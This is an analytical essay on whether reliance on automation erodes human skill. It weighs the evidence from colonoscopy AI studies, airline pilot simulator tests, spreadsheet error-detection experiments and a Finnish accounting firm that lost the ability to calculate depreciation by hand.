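Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. They compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with unaided colonoscopies from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it.

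The endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4%) before they began using AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patient differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 30% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is a comparison between two periods, and nobody assigned patients to those periods at random. It can be mistaken for the result of a randomised trial because the centres were taking part in one, called ACCEPT. Once they had the software, the date of the examination determined whether it was on or off. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* correctly reports that colonoscopies after that point "were randomly done either with or without AI assistance". Zhou (2025),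 in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper does not make clear whether all the unaided patients in the second period had been randomly allocated.

### What else changed that winter

The patients in the second period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and the endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. For age alone to lower the overall rate by six points, the share of patients aged 60 or over would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points, and a three-year change in the median is much too small for that. The second group also included more men, who have more adenomas. Adjusting for these differences hardly changed the result.

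Unrecorded differences between patients are harder to rule out. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Those people may have differed from the autumn's patients in ways that age and sex do not capture.

The suspension also brought the centres more patients of the kind studied. They performed 795 of these colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, even without counting the first 100 at each centre. Endoscopists with more patients may withdraw the camera faster. *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, which covers 31,780 examinations, reports a continuous relationship between withdrawal time and adenoma detection. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal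 time.

With the software switched on, the endoscopists' detection rate was 25.3%, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced. If they had become careless only when it was off, their rate with AI should have been at least 28.4%. It should have been about 34% if the software had helped as much as it did in a randomised trial of the same product, which found a relative gain of about 20%. The drop to 25.3% could be due to chance, but if it is real, something lowered detection both with and without the software. That could be the patients, the workload, or a less thorough way of searching that the endoscopists had adopted for all their examinations.

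Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these figures that many trials of AI may exaggerate the software's benefit. The doctors in the unaided group may have been using AI regularly, which could have made them worse without it. Zhou considers this hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether those doctors had used the tools before.

Most of the fall came from the five women among the endoscopists, who found adenomas in 37.5% of their patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The rate for the 14 men fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall figure in the second period would have been 26.4%. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more, and the difference between these small groups seems at least as likely to be due to chance. Because the result depends so heavily on five people, it is weaker evidence about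 endoscopists in general than 1,443 examinations might suggest.

### Lost skill or changed habits?

Even if AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. In the second period, the endoscopists still performed 648 colonoscopies without AI, or about 34 each, compared with 42 each in the first. They also performed about 39 each with AI, not counting those the researchers excluded. Doctors with decades of experience probably wouldn't lose a visual skill within three months while still using it two or three times a week.

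Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced endoscopists would be unlikely to change much over so short a time. They use this to dismiss the possibility that the endoscopists were getting worse for reasons unrelated to AI, but it is just as strong an argument against rapid skill loss from using AI.

Habits can change faster. Someone used to waiting for a mark to appear on the screen may search less actively, even on a day when no marks will appear. The paper similarly suggests that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. This is not automation bias in the usual sense, because the software produced nothing to follow on those days. It is not a loss of ability either, and the word "deskilling" in the paper's title is stronger than the data can support.

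The journal published several letters about the study in December 2025. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, proposed that doctors who have reliable software shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden areas of the colon or deciding what a growth is. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. This is plausible, but the Polish study did not measure those other parts of the job, so there is no evidence that they improved. Even if they did, a patient examined without AI would still be worse off if the doctor had stopped searching carefully.

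Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried, warning that trainees might never learn to search systematically. They cited an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was on. The adenoma detection rate also leaves out sessile serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer, and Budzyń and two of his co-authors agreed in their reply that any loss might be larger for these.

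Omer Ahmad, an endoscopist at University College London, wrote that the study offered "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling", The ASCO Post reported. Budzyń and his co-authors were more cautious in their reply than much of the commentary had been. They called the work "hypothesis-generating" and said the field still had to find out whether the effect was genuine.

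### Studies that found no decline

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 followed 13 endoscopists before they used AI, while they used it and after researchers removed it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies and measured the share in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. A polyp is any growth on the lining of the colon, whether or not it is an adenoma.

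| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding such a polyp were almost the same after exposure to AI as before it (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, but a smaller decline would fall within it. These six doctors had also used AI more than the Polish ones, averaging about 180 aided colonoscopies each.

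Pedersen and colleagues, who include Yuichi Mori, the Polish study's senior author, suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors worked without it for months after it was withdrawn in the trial. An effect that wears off soon after doctors stop using AI would appear in the Polish study and be largely absent from the Norwegian one. Such a short-lived effect would also be consistent with a change of habit.

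The Polish and Norwegian results may also differ for other reasons. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, and the Polish endoscopists may have missed mainly small ones, since they found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after AI was introduced as before. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the software while they had it, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to depend on it.

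The results for the inexperienced group are harder to interpret. Their examinations in the last phase took place on average about 17 months after those in the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden some harm from AI. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

A longer study, from a single Japanese hospital, had a similar result. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists from 2021 to 2023, when half the examination rooms had AI. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53. In the rooms without AI, those who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and the others neither improved nor declined. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that some of the researchers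 had helped develop the software. It also contrasted the study with the Polish one, saying that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, although all the endoscopists in the Polish study were highly experienced.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI, and suggests that the software distracts them with trivial growths. The hospital did not assign patients at random, so another possibility is that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI. In that case the unaided results partly reflect which patients were examined, which also makes the study less reassuring about skill.

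In one small study of endoscopists, training with AI did not appear to prevent newcomers from learning to search. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies that each performed after training, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others. The AI-trained group also spent about a minute longer on each examination, possibly because frequent alerts during training had taught them to look closely.

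This is the opposite of missed learning, but the evidence is weak. The reported confidence interval for the difference, 2.9 to 7.6 points, is based on the 6,000 patients and doesn't account for there being only six doctors. Detection rates before AI ranged from 22% to 46% among Pedersen's seven inexperienced endoscopists. With differences that large between individuals, two groups of three doctors could easily be five points apart by chance.

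It is more likely than not that a few months of AI use do little lasting damage to an experienced endoscopist's ability. There is much less evidence about doctors who have used AI on nearly every patient for years. The Japanese endoscopists had AI in only half their rooms, so their results do not show the effect of such heavy use.

### Pilots without their automation

In a flight simulator, every pilot can face the same conditions, which removes the problem of changing patients. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and guides the aircraft along it.

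To test hand control, the researchers had the pilots follow a programmed route with the autopilot on, then with it off, and then without the display that tells them which control movements to make as well. During arrival at the airport, the pilots strayed more than 300 feet from 1 of 48 assigned altitudes with the autopilot and from 5 of 48 in each manual condition. They missed assigned speeds by more than 10 knots in 4 of 48 cases with the autopilot, and in 11 and 7 of 48 in the two manual conditions. The researchers found no statistically significant effect of automation during arrival and judged these skills mostly intact. The pilots had more difficulty when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 speeds in one manual condition.

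The researchers then took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons. All but one could still tune the equipment. But they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes by an average of 4,686 feet, compared with less than 1,000 feet in the earlier test. An error that large suggests that a pilot lost track of the assigned altitude rather than struggled to hold it.

The part of the experiment most like checking a tool involved faulty instruments. The researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of failures, then introduced three instrument failures. In two of them, only the pilot's own heading indicator or altimeter was wrong, so comparing it with the other instruments would reveal the fault. In the third, they blocked the system that supplies all the airspeed indicators, so they all showed the same wrong speed. Comparing them could not reveal the fault,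 and the pilots had to notice that the reading did not fit the rest of the flight.

Casner and colleagues found that pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with these thinking tasks than with hand control. In the hand-control test, pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, but 7% of the time when flying with the least help. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. Staying mentally involved may therefore preserve some of the skill, though less able pilots may just be more likely to let their minds wander.

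The contrast between the 747 pilots' manual and mental skills agrees with a 1971 experiment, described by Casner and colleagues, in which people trained to fly by instruments lost much more procedural knowledge than hand control after four months away. But the 747 pilots had also practised the two kinds of skill unequally. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to maintain their skills, while none practised navigating by beacons alone. The 747 study also had no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it shows what they could not do well but not how much skill they had lost.

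Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand. The pilots were captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month and spend most of each one on autopilot, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or the time since flight school.

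An earlier experiment suggests how large the difference is. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains, who had made an average of 3.4 landings in the past month, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had made an average of 16.6. Seven of the captains and two of the first officers exceeded the limits allowed in a licensing test. The captains had more than four times as many flying hours, but they were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. The 2016 study included both ranks in each fleet, which made it easier to separate the effect of practice from that of age.

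These experiments are stronger evidence for skill loss than the colonoscopy studies, because they connect poor performance with a lack of recent practice. The pilots had also gone much longer without practice than the Polish endoscopists. But long-haul pilots would land less often even without an autopilot, so automation is only part of the cause. Landing by hand is also a physical skill, while the work of an accountant or a radiologist is more like the navigation and fault-finding in Casner's experiment.

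### How to tell lost skill from reduced effort

Gan and Gan propose combining repeated unaided tests with records of how much people practise. Researchers could also test whether a tool causes a decline by choosing at random which clinics get it now and which get it a year later, using the second group as the comparison.

Such a trial would need about 6,800 unaided colonoscopies, nearly five times as many as the Polish study, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adenoma detection from 28.4% to 22.4% beyond any change in the comparison group. Each group would need about 1,700 before the tool arrived and 1,700 afterwards. The total would be higher if the tool affects some doctors much more than others.

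Even this would not distinguish lost skill from reduced effort. To do that, researchers could also test the same doctors before and after, asking them to find known adenomas in recorded examinations and giving them an incentive to do their best, such as a reward for accuracy. If their detection rate in the clinic fell but their test scores did not, they could still recognise adenomas and were probably searching less hard. If both fell, skill loss would be the better explanation. The test would not measure how well a doctor steers the camera, so researchers would also have to measure withdrawal time and how much of the lining the doctor inspected.

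The test would be easier to run with radiologists, because they can all read the same mammograms. But researchers would have to collect the first scores before AI became routine, which is no longer possible at clinics that already use it for every patient.

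## How well do people find errors in spreadsheets and calculated figures?

Accountants can check their work more easily than radiologists can, because some of their totals have to agree. In double-entry bookkeeping, which merchants used for centuries before computers, every transaction goes into two accounts, as a debit in one and an equal credit in the other. A shop that pays $5,400 in rent debits its rent account and credits its cash account by that amount. At the end of the month, the bookkeeper prepares a trial balance, which lists the balance of every account, with debit balances in one column and credit balances in the other, and adds up each column. If the two totals differ, somebody has made a mistake.

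Suppose the bookkeeper wrote $4,500 in the rent account instead of $5,400. The debit column is then $900 short, and 900 is divisible by 9, which suggests two swapped digits. Swapping neighbouring digits a and b turns 10a + b into 10b + a, a difference of 9(a − b). If the digits are further to the left, the difference is the same with zeros added. Since 900 ÷ 9 = 100, the swapped digits are probably in the thousands and hundreds places and differ by one, so the bookkeeper can start with amounts such as 4,500 or 2,300.

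The test can mislead, because about one difference in nine divides by 9 by chance, and a slipped decimal point also produces a difference that divides by 9. For example, entering 5,400 as 540 leaves a difference of 4,860, which is 9 × 540. The trial balance also doesn't reveal when a bookkeeper has left out a transaction or recorded it in the wrong account. But when the totals disagree, the bookkeeper at least knows there is an error.

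A spreadsheet gives no such warning unless its builder adds one. Suppose a department lists twelve expenses in rows 2 to 13, but the formula for the total adds only rows 2 to 12, perhaps because somebody added the last expense later. The total is too low, but no other figure has to equal it. The profit formula is correct, but it subtracts this total, so its result is too high. If the table has a column for each month, the builder can add the figures both down and across and compare the two grand totals, but even these will agree if both leave out row 13.

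Accounting software keeps the ledger in balance, so these errors arise mainly in the budgets, forecasts and side calculations that people do outside it. Fidelity's accountant left out the minus sign in a spreadsheet of this kind.

Checking a spreadsheet's result against a calculation by hand is often impossible. Raymond Panko, a business professor at the University of Hawaii who has studied spreadsheet errors since the 1990s, points out in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) that most spreadsheets go well beyond anything people calculated manually before, so there may be nothing to compare them with except another spreadsheet. The remaining way to check them is to read the formulas one by one.

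### Searching for planted errors

Researchers have planted errors in spreadsheets and asked people to find them. Across nine such experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people found an average of 60% of the errors, according to *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016).

Expertise did little to help people find spreadsheet errors in a 1993 study by Dennis Galletta and colleagues, *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*. Thirty certified public accountants and 30 MBA students looked for up to two errors in each of six small spreadsheets. They found only about 55% of the errors, although these were simple and conspicuous. The accountants did slightly better than the students. People with more spreadsheet experience worked faster but found no more errors.

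Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, found a larger advantage for professionals. They gave a spreadsheet with 42 errors to 13 people who worked with spreadsheets, 8 of them accountants, and to 34 accounting and finance students. The professionals corrected 72% of the errors and the students 58%. Four of the errors were clerical, such as misspellings, and most professionals thought these irrelevant. Without those four, the figures are about 77% and 63%. The sample of professionals was small, and they may have been keener than most because they had agreed individually to take part.

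The students did better than the professionals on one formula, which compared spending with a limit of 7,000 although instructions on the sheet made clear that the limit was 70,000. Fifty-eight percent of the students corrected it, but only 5 of the 13 professionals did. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the formula's logic so easily that they did not look closely at the number. Another formula took a figure from the wrong cell. Five professionals corrected it, while six noticed the error but replaced it with another error.

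Some of the missed errors were in cells people never examined. Bishop and McDaid recorded every cell participants selected, and found that those who inspected more cells corrected more errors. Differences in coverage accounted for about 64% of the variation in scores. This suggests thoroughness matters a great deal, although people who are good at finding errors may also be more willing to keep looking.

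### What a second and third reader add

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 undergraduates searched a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. They found 63% of the errors alone and 83% in groups. The improvement came entirely from pooling errors that members had already found alone, and one group missed an error that a member had found earlier.

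If each person independently had a 37% chance of missing any given error, all three would miss it 0.37³ = 5% of the time, and groups would find 95% of errors. They fell well short of that because some errors are hard for everyone, so people tend to miss the same ones. Bishop and McDaid saw the same pattern when they combined the results of every possible trio of their students. The trios found 81% of errors on average, while independent misses would have given 93%. As with readers and software in mammography, adding another checker helps less than you would expect from the individual scores.

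The kind of error makes a large difference. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, describe a 2004 experiment by Warren Anderson, who planted 15 errors and tested both 65 people and 11 checking programs. The people had used spreadsheets for almost seven years on average. These are some of the results:

| Planted error | Found by people | Flagged by software |
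|---|---|---|
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Formula covers only part of a range | 52% | 55% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| Mistyped data | 32% | 0% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Faulty lookup formula | 6% | 9% |
| All 15 errors | 37% | 27% |

Almost half of these experienced users therefore missed a formula that left out part of its range, even though they were looking for errors. A missing variable in a formula was relatively easy to spot, but leaving out a whole item is more dangerous. If a company has ten major costs and the builder forgets one, no cell contains anything wrong, so the checker has to know what should have been there.

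Planted errors may differ from those that people make naturally, so Aurigemma and Panko used spreadsheets that business students had built from a written description, containing the students' own mistakes. People found about the same share of these errors as in the earlier experiments. The two error-checking programs that Aurigemma and Panko tried on natural errors were almost useless, whereas two other programs had scored 80% or more in a 2001 test with planted errors. Because the programs were different, the kind of error may not explain the whole difference. Still, a company that tests its checking software only on planted errors could badly overestimate how well it works.

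All these scores are hit rates without matching false-alarm rates, so nobody can calculate d′ from them.

### Why people trust their own spreadsheets

People greatly underestimate how many errors they make. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) describes an experiment in which students built a spreadsheet and then estimated the chance that it contained a mistake. Their median estimate was 10%, but 86% of them had made at least one. When the researchers told the class that 14% had made no mistakes and asked who thought they were in that group, well over half raised their hands. The undergraduates who searched for planted errors while working alone were also overconfident.

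Panko attributes this to the fact that people remember the mistakes they caught but don't know how many they missed, so every correction makes them feel more competent. A programmer's mistake may crash the program, but a wrong spreadsheet formula usually produces a number that looks like any other.

People most often check a spreadsheet by glancing over the results to see whether they look reasonable. Fidelity's $4.32 figure would have passed this check. Panko considers such a glance a good start but knows of no evidence that it substantially reduces errors, or even that it catches the most serious ones.

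### How common are errors in working spreadsheets?

Published estimates of the share of spreadsheets with errors range from 24% to 94%, mostly because auditors counted different things. The lower figure comes from Panko's summary of seven field audits covering 367 spreadsheets. But 273 of those spreadsheets came from a single audit, which counted only errors large enough to require an extra tax payment and found them in 11% of spreadsheets. In the audits from 1997 onwards, 91% of 54 spreadsheets had errors. One of these audits counted only spreadsheets whose results were off by at least 5%, and another counted only "major errors".

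The 94% comes from a later list of 85 spreadsheets, which auditors typically examined for several days each. Most of the audits were commercial. Companies probably pay for those when a spreadsheet is large and important, so the figure may not apply to household budgets or office lists.

A high percentage is also almost inevitable in a large spreadsheet. Researchers define the cell error rate as the share of cells in which an error originates, leaving out cells that are wrong only because they depend on another cell. If each of n formulas has the same independent chance p of containing an error, the chance that the spreadsheet contains at least one is:

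1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each formula has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that a spreadsheet contains at least one error is 40% with 25 formulas and 87% with 100. Spreadsheets in large companies often have thousands of formulas, although many are copies of one another. It is therefore unsurprising to find that 94% of them contain an error, and we can infer little from that figure about how much harm the errors do.

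The audit in *A Spreadsheet Auditing Tool Evaluated in an Industrial Context* (2008) found errors in about 3% of the cells in use, but no hugely wrong results. Many of the errors were poor practices that could produce wrong figures if someone later changed the spreadsheet. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) describes an audit of 50 working spreadsheets in which a single mistake affected about ten cells on average, so counting faulty cells instead of mistakes would give a total about ten times as high.

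The audits also suggest that many organisations hardly check at all. Aurigemma and Panko report that working spreadsheets have almost as many errors per cell as newly built ones. Software companies start with a similar error rate but spend 30% to 40% of their development effort on testing and inspection, and reduce the rate to between 0.1% and 0.2% of lines. In a spreadsheet with 1,000 separate formulas and 20 errors, one reader who finds 60% would leave 8, and a group that finds 83% would leave 3 or 4. If most of the 20 remain after years of use, a lack of checking explains this better than a lack of skill.

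Thorough checking is expensive. By Aurigemma and Panko's account, a commercial inspection takes a team of three to five people about 50 hours each.

### How two costly errors came to light

In 2010 the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper on public debt in 20 advanced economies. They reported that growth since the Second World War averaged −0.1% a year when a country's debt exceeded 90% of its GDP, compared with about 3% or 4% at lower levels of debt. Politicians in the United States and Europe cited the paper to argue for spending cuts.

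Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, found that a formula in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet averaged only rows 30 to 44, although the countries occupied rows 30 to 49. This left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Counting the rows in the formula would have exposed the omission, because it covered only 15 of the 20 countries.

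Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, found Reinhart and Rogoff's error after repeatedly failing to reproduce their results for a term paper. Robert Pollin, one of his professors, at first assumed Herndon must be wrong because Reinhart and Rogoff were so eminent, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). Krudy reported in *How a student took on eminent economists on debt issue* (2013) that Herndon then asked them for their working file, saw the mistake and had a second person look at it.

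When Herndon recalculated the results from the published data, he could see that they did not match the paper's, but not why. He needed the spreadsheet to find the cause, and other readers of the paper did not have it. By then, more than three years had passed since Reinhart and Rogoff first presented their findings.

In *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) accepted that they had left out the rows and calculated that including them raised average growth in the high-debt group by only 0.3 percentage points. Herndon and colleagues put the correct average at 2.2%, or 2.3 points above the published figure, but most of that gap comes from other decisions. Reinhart and Rogoff had omitted some early postwar years for three countries and given each country equal weight, so a single year in New Zealand, when the economy shrank by 7.6%, counted as much as 19 years in Britain. Someone who checked only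 the formulas would have missed these decisions. Rogoff (2013) admitted the formula error but rejected the critics' wider claims.

In the other case, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. Banks use Value at Risk to estimate how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. A formula error in the bank's spreadsheet made this estimate too low, according to Treasury & Risk's *spreadsheet snags* (2013).

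Forensic Legibility's *case 088* explains that the formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result. For example, if a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 9.5% of the average, 105, but only 4.8% of the sum, 210. The error therefore made the market look half as volatile as it was. Anyone who worked through one such case by hand could have noticed the error, but the final risk estimate has no obvious right value to check against. The model was also new, so a change in its output would not have seemed strange.

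Traders at other firms and journalists, rather than any check on the spreadsheet, raised the alarm when they noticed JPMorgan's unusually large positions. The bank's task force reported the formula error in January 2013, after the losses had occurred. GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reports that the task force blamed a series of operational errors in the new model, not just the formula error, for hiding the losses.

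### Calculators that give wrong answers

Spreadsheet experiments test whether people can find someone else's mistakes when they know to look for them. But people often use a tool with no particular reason to doubt it. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) studied this situation in *When calculators lie* by giving university students an on-screen calculator that sometimes showed wrong answers. The mathematics educator Robert Reys and colleagues had used rigged calculators earlier, and LaCour and colleagues note that previous studies with this method examined how far highly numerate people defer to the calculator.

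In the first of three experiments, the calculator added 15% to the answers to two of six problems. For 1,994 − 1,942, it showed 60 instead of 52. The researchers counted students as suspicious if they entered the correct answer anyway or typed the calculation in again. Only 20 of the 94 students who used the calculator on this problem did either. For 6,766 ÷ 12, it showed 648 instead of about 564, and only 8 of 109 showed suspicion. At the end, 4 of the 120 students with a rigged calculator said they had doubted it.

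Larger errors were often, but not always, easier to notice. In the second experiment, the calculator added 120%. More than half of the students who used it for the subtraction were suspicious (53 of 87), but only 16 of 110 were suspicious of the division, for which it showed about 1,240. A rough check would have ruled that out, since 12 × 1,000 is far more than 6,766. Only 26 of 99 questioned the answer 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9, although the product of two numbers between 0 and 1 can never be more than 1.

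Students noticed the large errors more often when the researchers presented the problem as a real situation. For the subtraction, students had to find the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942, and the calculator gave 114. Students who scored higher on a numeracy test were also more likely to become suspicious. Delaying the calculator's answer by four seconds had no detectable effect. In the third experiment, the researchers offered the best performers a chance to win a $5 gift card. Students scored higher on the numeracy questions than in the earlier experiments, but they were no more suspicious of the calculator.

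All the participants were undergraduates who took part for course credit, so the results may not apply to accountants who sign off accounts. The results also do not separate automation bias from missed learning, because a student who accepted 3.45 may have known that it was impossible and not thought about it, or may not have known. The link with numeracy suggests that a lack of knowledge was part of the problem.

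### Did people once find more?

People are evidently poor at finding errors in calculated figures, but these experiments do not show that they have become worse at it, because none included bookkeepers who kept ledgers by hand.

Results from other kinds of work give some reason to doubt that people have become much worse at finding errors. Panko reports that proofreaders catch 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones, while programmers who inspect code on their own find 20% to 40% of the errors. In a study from 1984, when office spreadsheets were new, people caught about half of their own logical errors in mathematics. People who check complex material normally seem to miss many errors, whether or not software has taken over the work. The spreadsheet experiments from 1993 to 2008 show no clear downward trend either, although their tasks differed too much for a firm comparison.

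Moving from paper to screen may have made checking harder, even for people whose skill was unchanged. In *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection* (1996), Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues had 113 MBA students search for eight errors. Students with printed spreadsheets found more errors than those who used only a screen, but they also took longer. Being able to see the formulas made no noticeable difference.

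The loss of the trial balance probably matters more. A bookkeeper whose columns disagreed by $900 knew that there was an error, roughly what kind it was and when the search was over. Someone reviewing a spreadsheet usually knows none of this, so today's checkers could miss more errors than their predecessors did even if they are no less skilled. More direct evidence of skill loss comes from an accounting firm whose staff had to work without software they had long relied on.

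## What happened when accountants had to work without their software?

In 2015 an accounting company in Finland retired the program it had used for years to calculate its clients' depreciation. Several of its accountants then found that they could not do the work themselves, although they were legally responsible for the results. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the case without naming the company or its software. The researchers learned of the problem by chance in November 2016, while interviewing staff about automation in general, when three experienced accountants mentioned that they were struggling with a task a computer used to do.

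### The task

A fixed asset is something a business keeps for years, such as a machine or a building. Depreciation spreads its cost over the years of use. A company may calculate depreciation one way in its own accounts and another way for tax, and its accountant then has to track the difference from year to year.

In a simplified example, a company buys a machine for €100,000. It writes off €20,000 a year in its accounts, but the tax rules let it deduct 30% of the remaining value each year.

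| Year | Depreciation in the accounts | Depreciation for tax | Total for tax minus total in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €20,000 | €30,000 | €10,000 |
| 2 | €20,000 | €21,000 | €11,000 |
| 3 | €20,000 | €14,700 | €5,700 |
| 4 | €20,000 | €10,290 | −€4,010 |
| 5 | €20,000 | €7,203 | −€16,807 |

For the first three years, the company has deducted more for tax in total than it has recorded as depreciation in its accounts, and after that it has deducted less. After five years the machine has no value left in the accounts, but the company can still deduct €16,807 for tax. In Finland, depreciation that a company has recorded in its accounts but not yet deducted for tax is called "shelf-depreciation". Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, the first report on the case, that it requires an extra tax form.

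The last column is a running total, so an accountant who forgot the difference in the first two years would carry an error of €11,000 into every later year. Someone who understands the method can check any year's total by subtracting the value left for tax from the value left in the accounts. After two years, that is €60,000 − €49,000 = €11,000. But some of the company's clients, such as energy producers, owned many assets, and an old mismatch is hard to trace. Finnish law also gives little practical guidance on filling in the forms, so accountants learned mainly on the job.

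### How the accountants came to trust the program

Until 2008 the accountants did much of this by hand, with a system that did not fit the Finnish rules. The company then bought a specialised program. The accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the program calculated the rest and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. Rinta-Kahila points out in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the program followed fixed rules and did not use AI.

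The program made almost no mistakes, and queries from the tax office, once routine, nearly stopped. "You didn't have to think about anything at all," recalled an accountant who had been with the company for 15 years. The accountants began sending the program's reports to the tax office without checking them, although checking them was part of their job. When the tax office did ask a question, one accountant copied the program's answer into the reply.

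As a precaution, the company had chosen a program that could show how it arrived at a figure. It had also appointed one accountant as "key user", who attended outside training and passed the knowledge on to the others.

Neither worked as intended. The accountants rarely opened the explanations, because the figures were right anyway. One of them often stopped listening during internal training sessions, since the vendor would build any new rule into the program. The company encouraged the other accountants to attend outside courses but did not require it, and nobody tested what they knew. The remaining knowledge was concentrated in one person, the key user.

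Managers had no obvious sign of trouble, because the reports were correct whether or not the sender understood them. The team leader later said that while the program was in use, nobody had recognised that skills could erode.

### What went wrong

In 2015 the company's management decided to move all accounting to a single system. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do the calculations in Excel, where people often overlook errors even when searching for them.

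Before the switch, the accountants had asked for certain features, but they could not give a full list because they did not know everything the old program did. According to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, the people planning the new system left out a function they took to be a "luxury feature", but which actually allocated the depreciation differences, the running totals in the example above. The key user, who disagreed with the decision to drop the old program, left the company soon afterwards.

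For up to two years, nobody allocated the differences. One accountant said the team had not known that the program did this, or that anyone had to. This gap is more serious than being slow or out of practice, because an accountant who does not know that a step exists cannot check whether the software did it correctly.

The published accounts differ on how the problem was discovered. Rinta-Kahila writes that the company learned of it only after a client found errors in the manual reports. In the 2023 version, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatched balance sheets some months after the switch, while in the 2018 version, the accountants noticed that the figures did not match. The company had to hire consultants from the old program's vendor to trace the missing amounts and correct the tax reports. One accountant recalled a client asking how it could trust the company's figures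 now.

The head of the unit, who knew the subject well, asked an accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from. The accountant said they came from the program's report.

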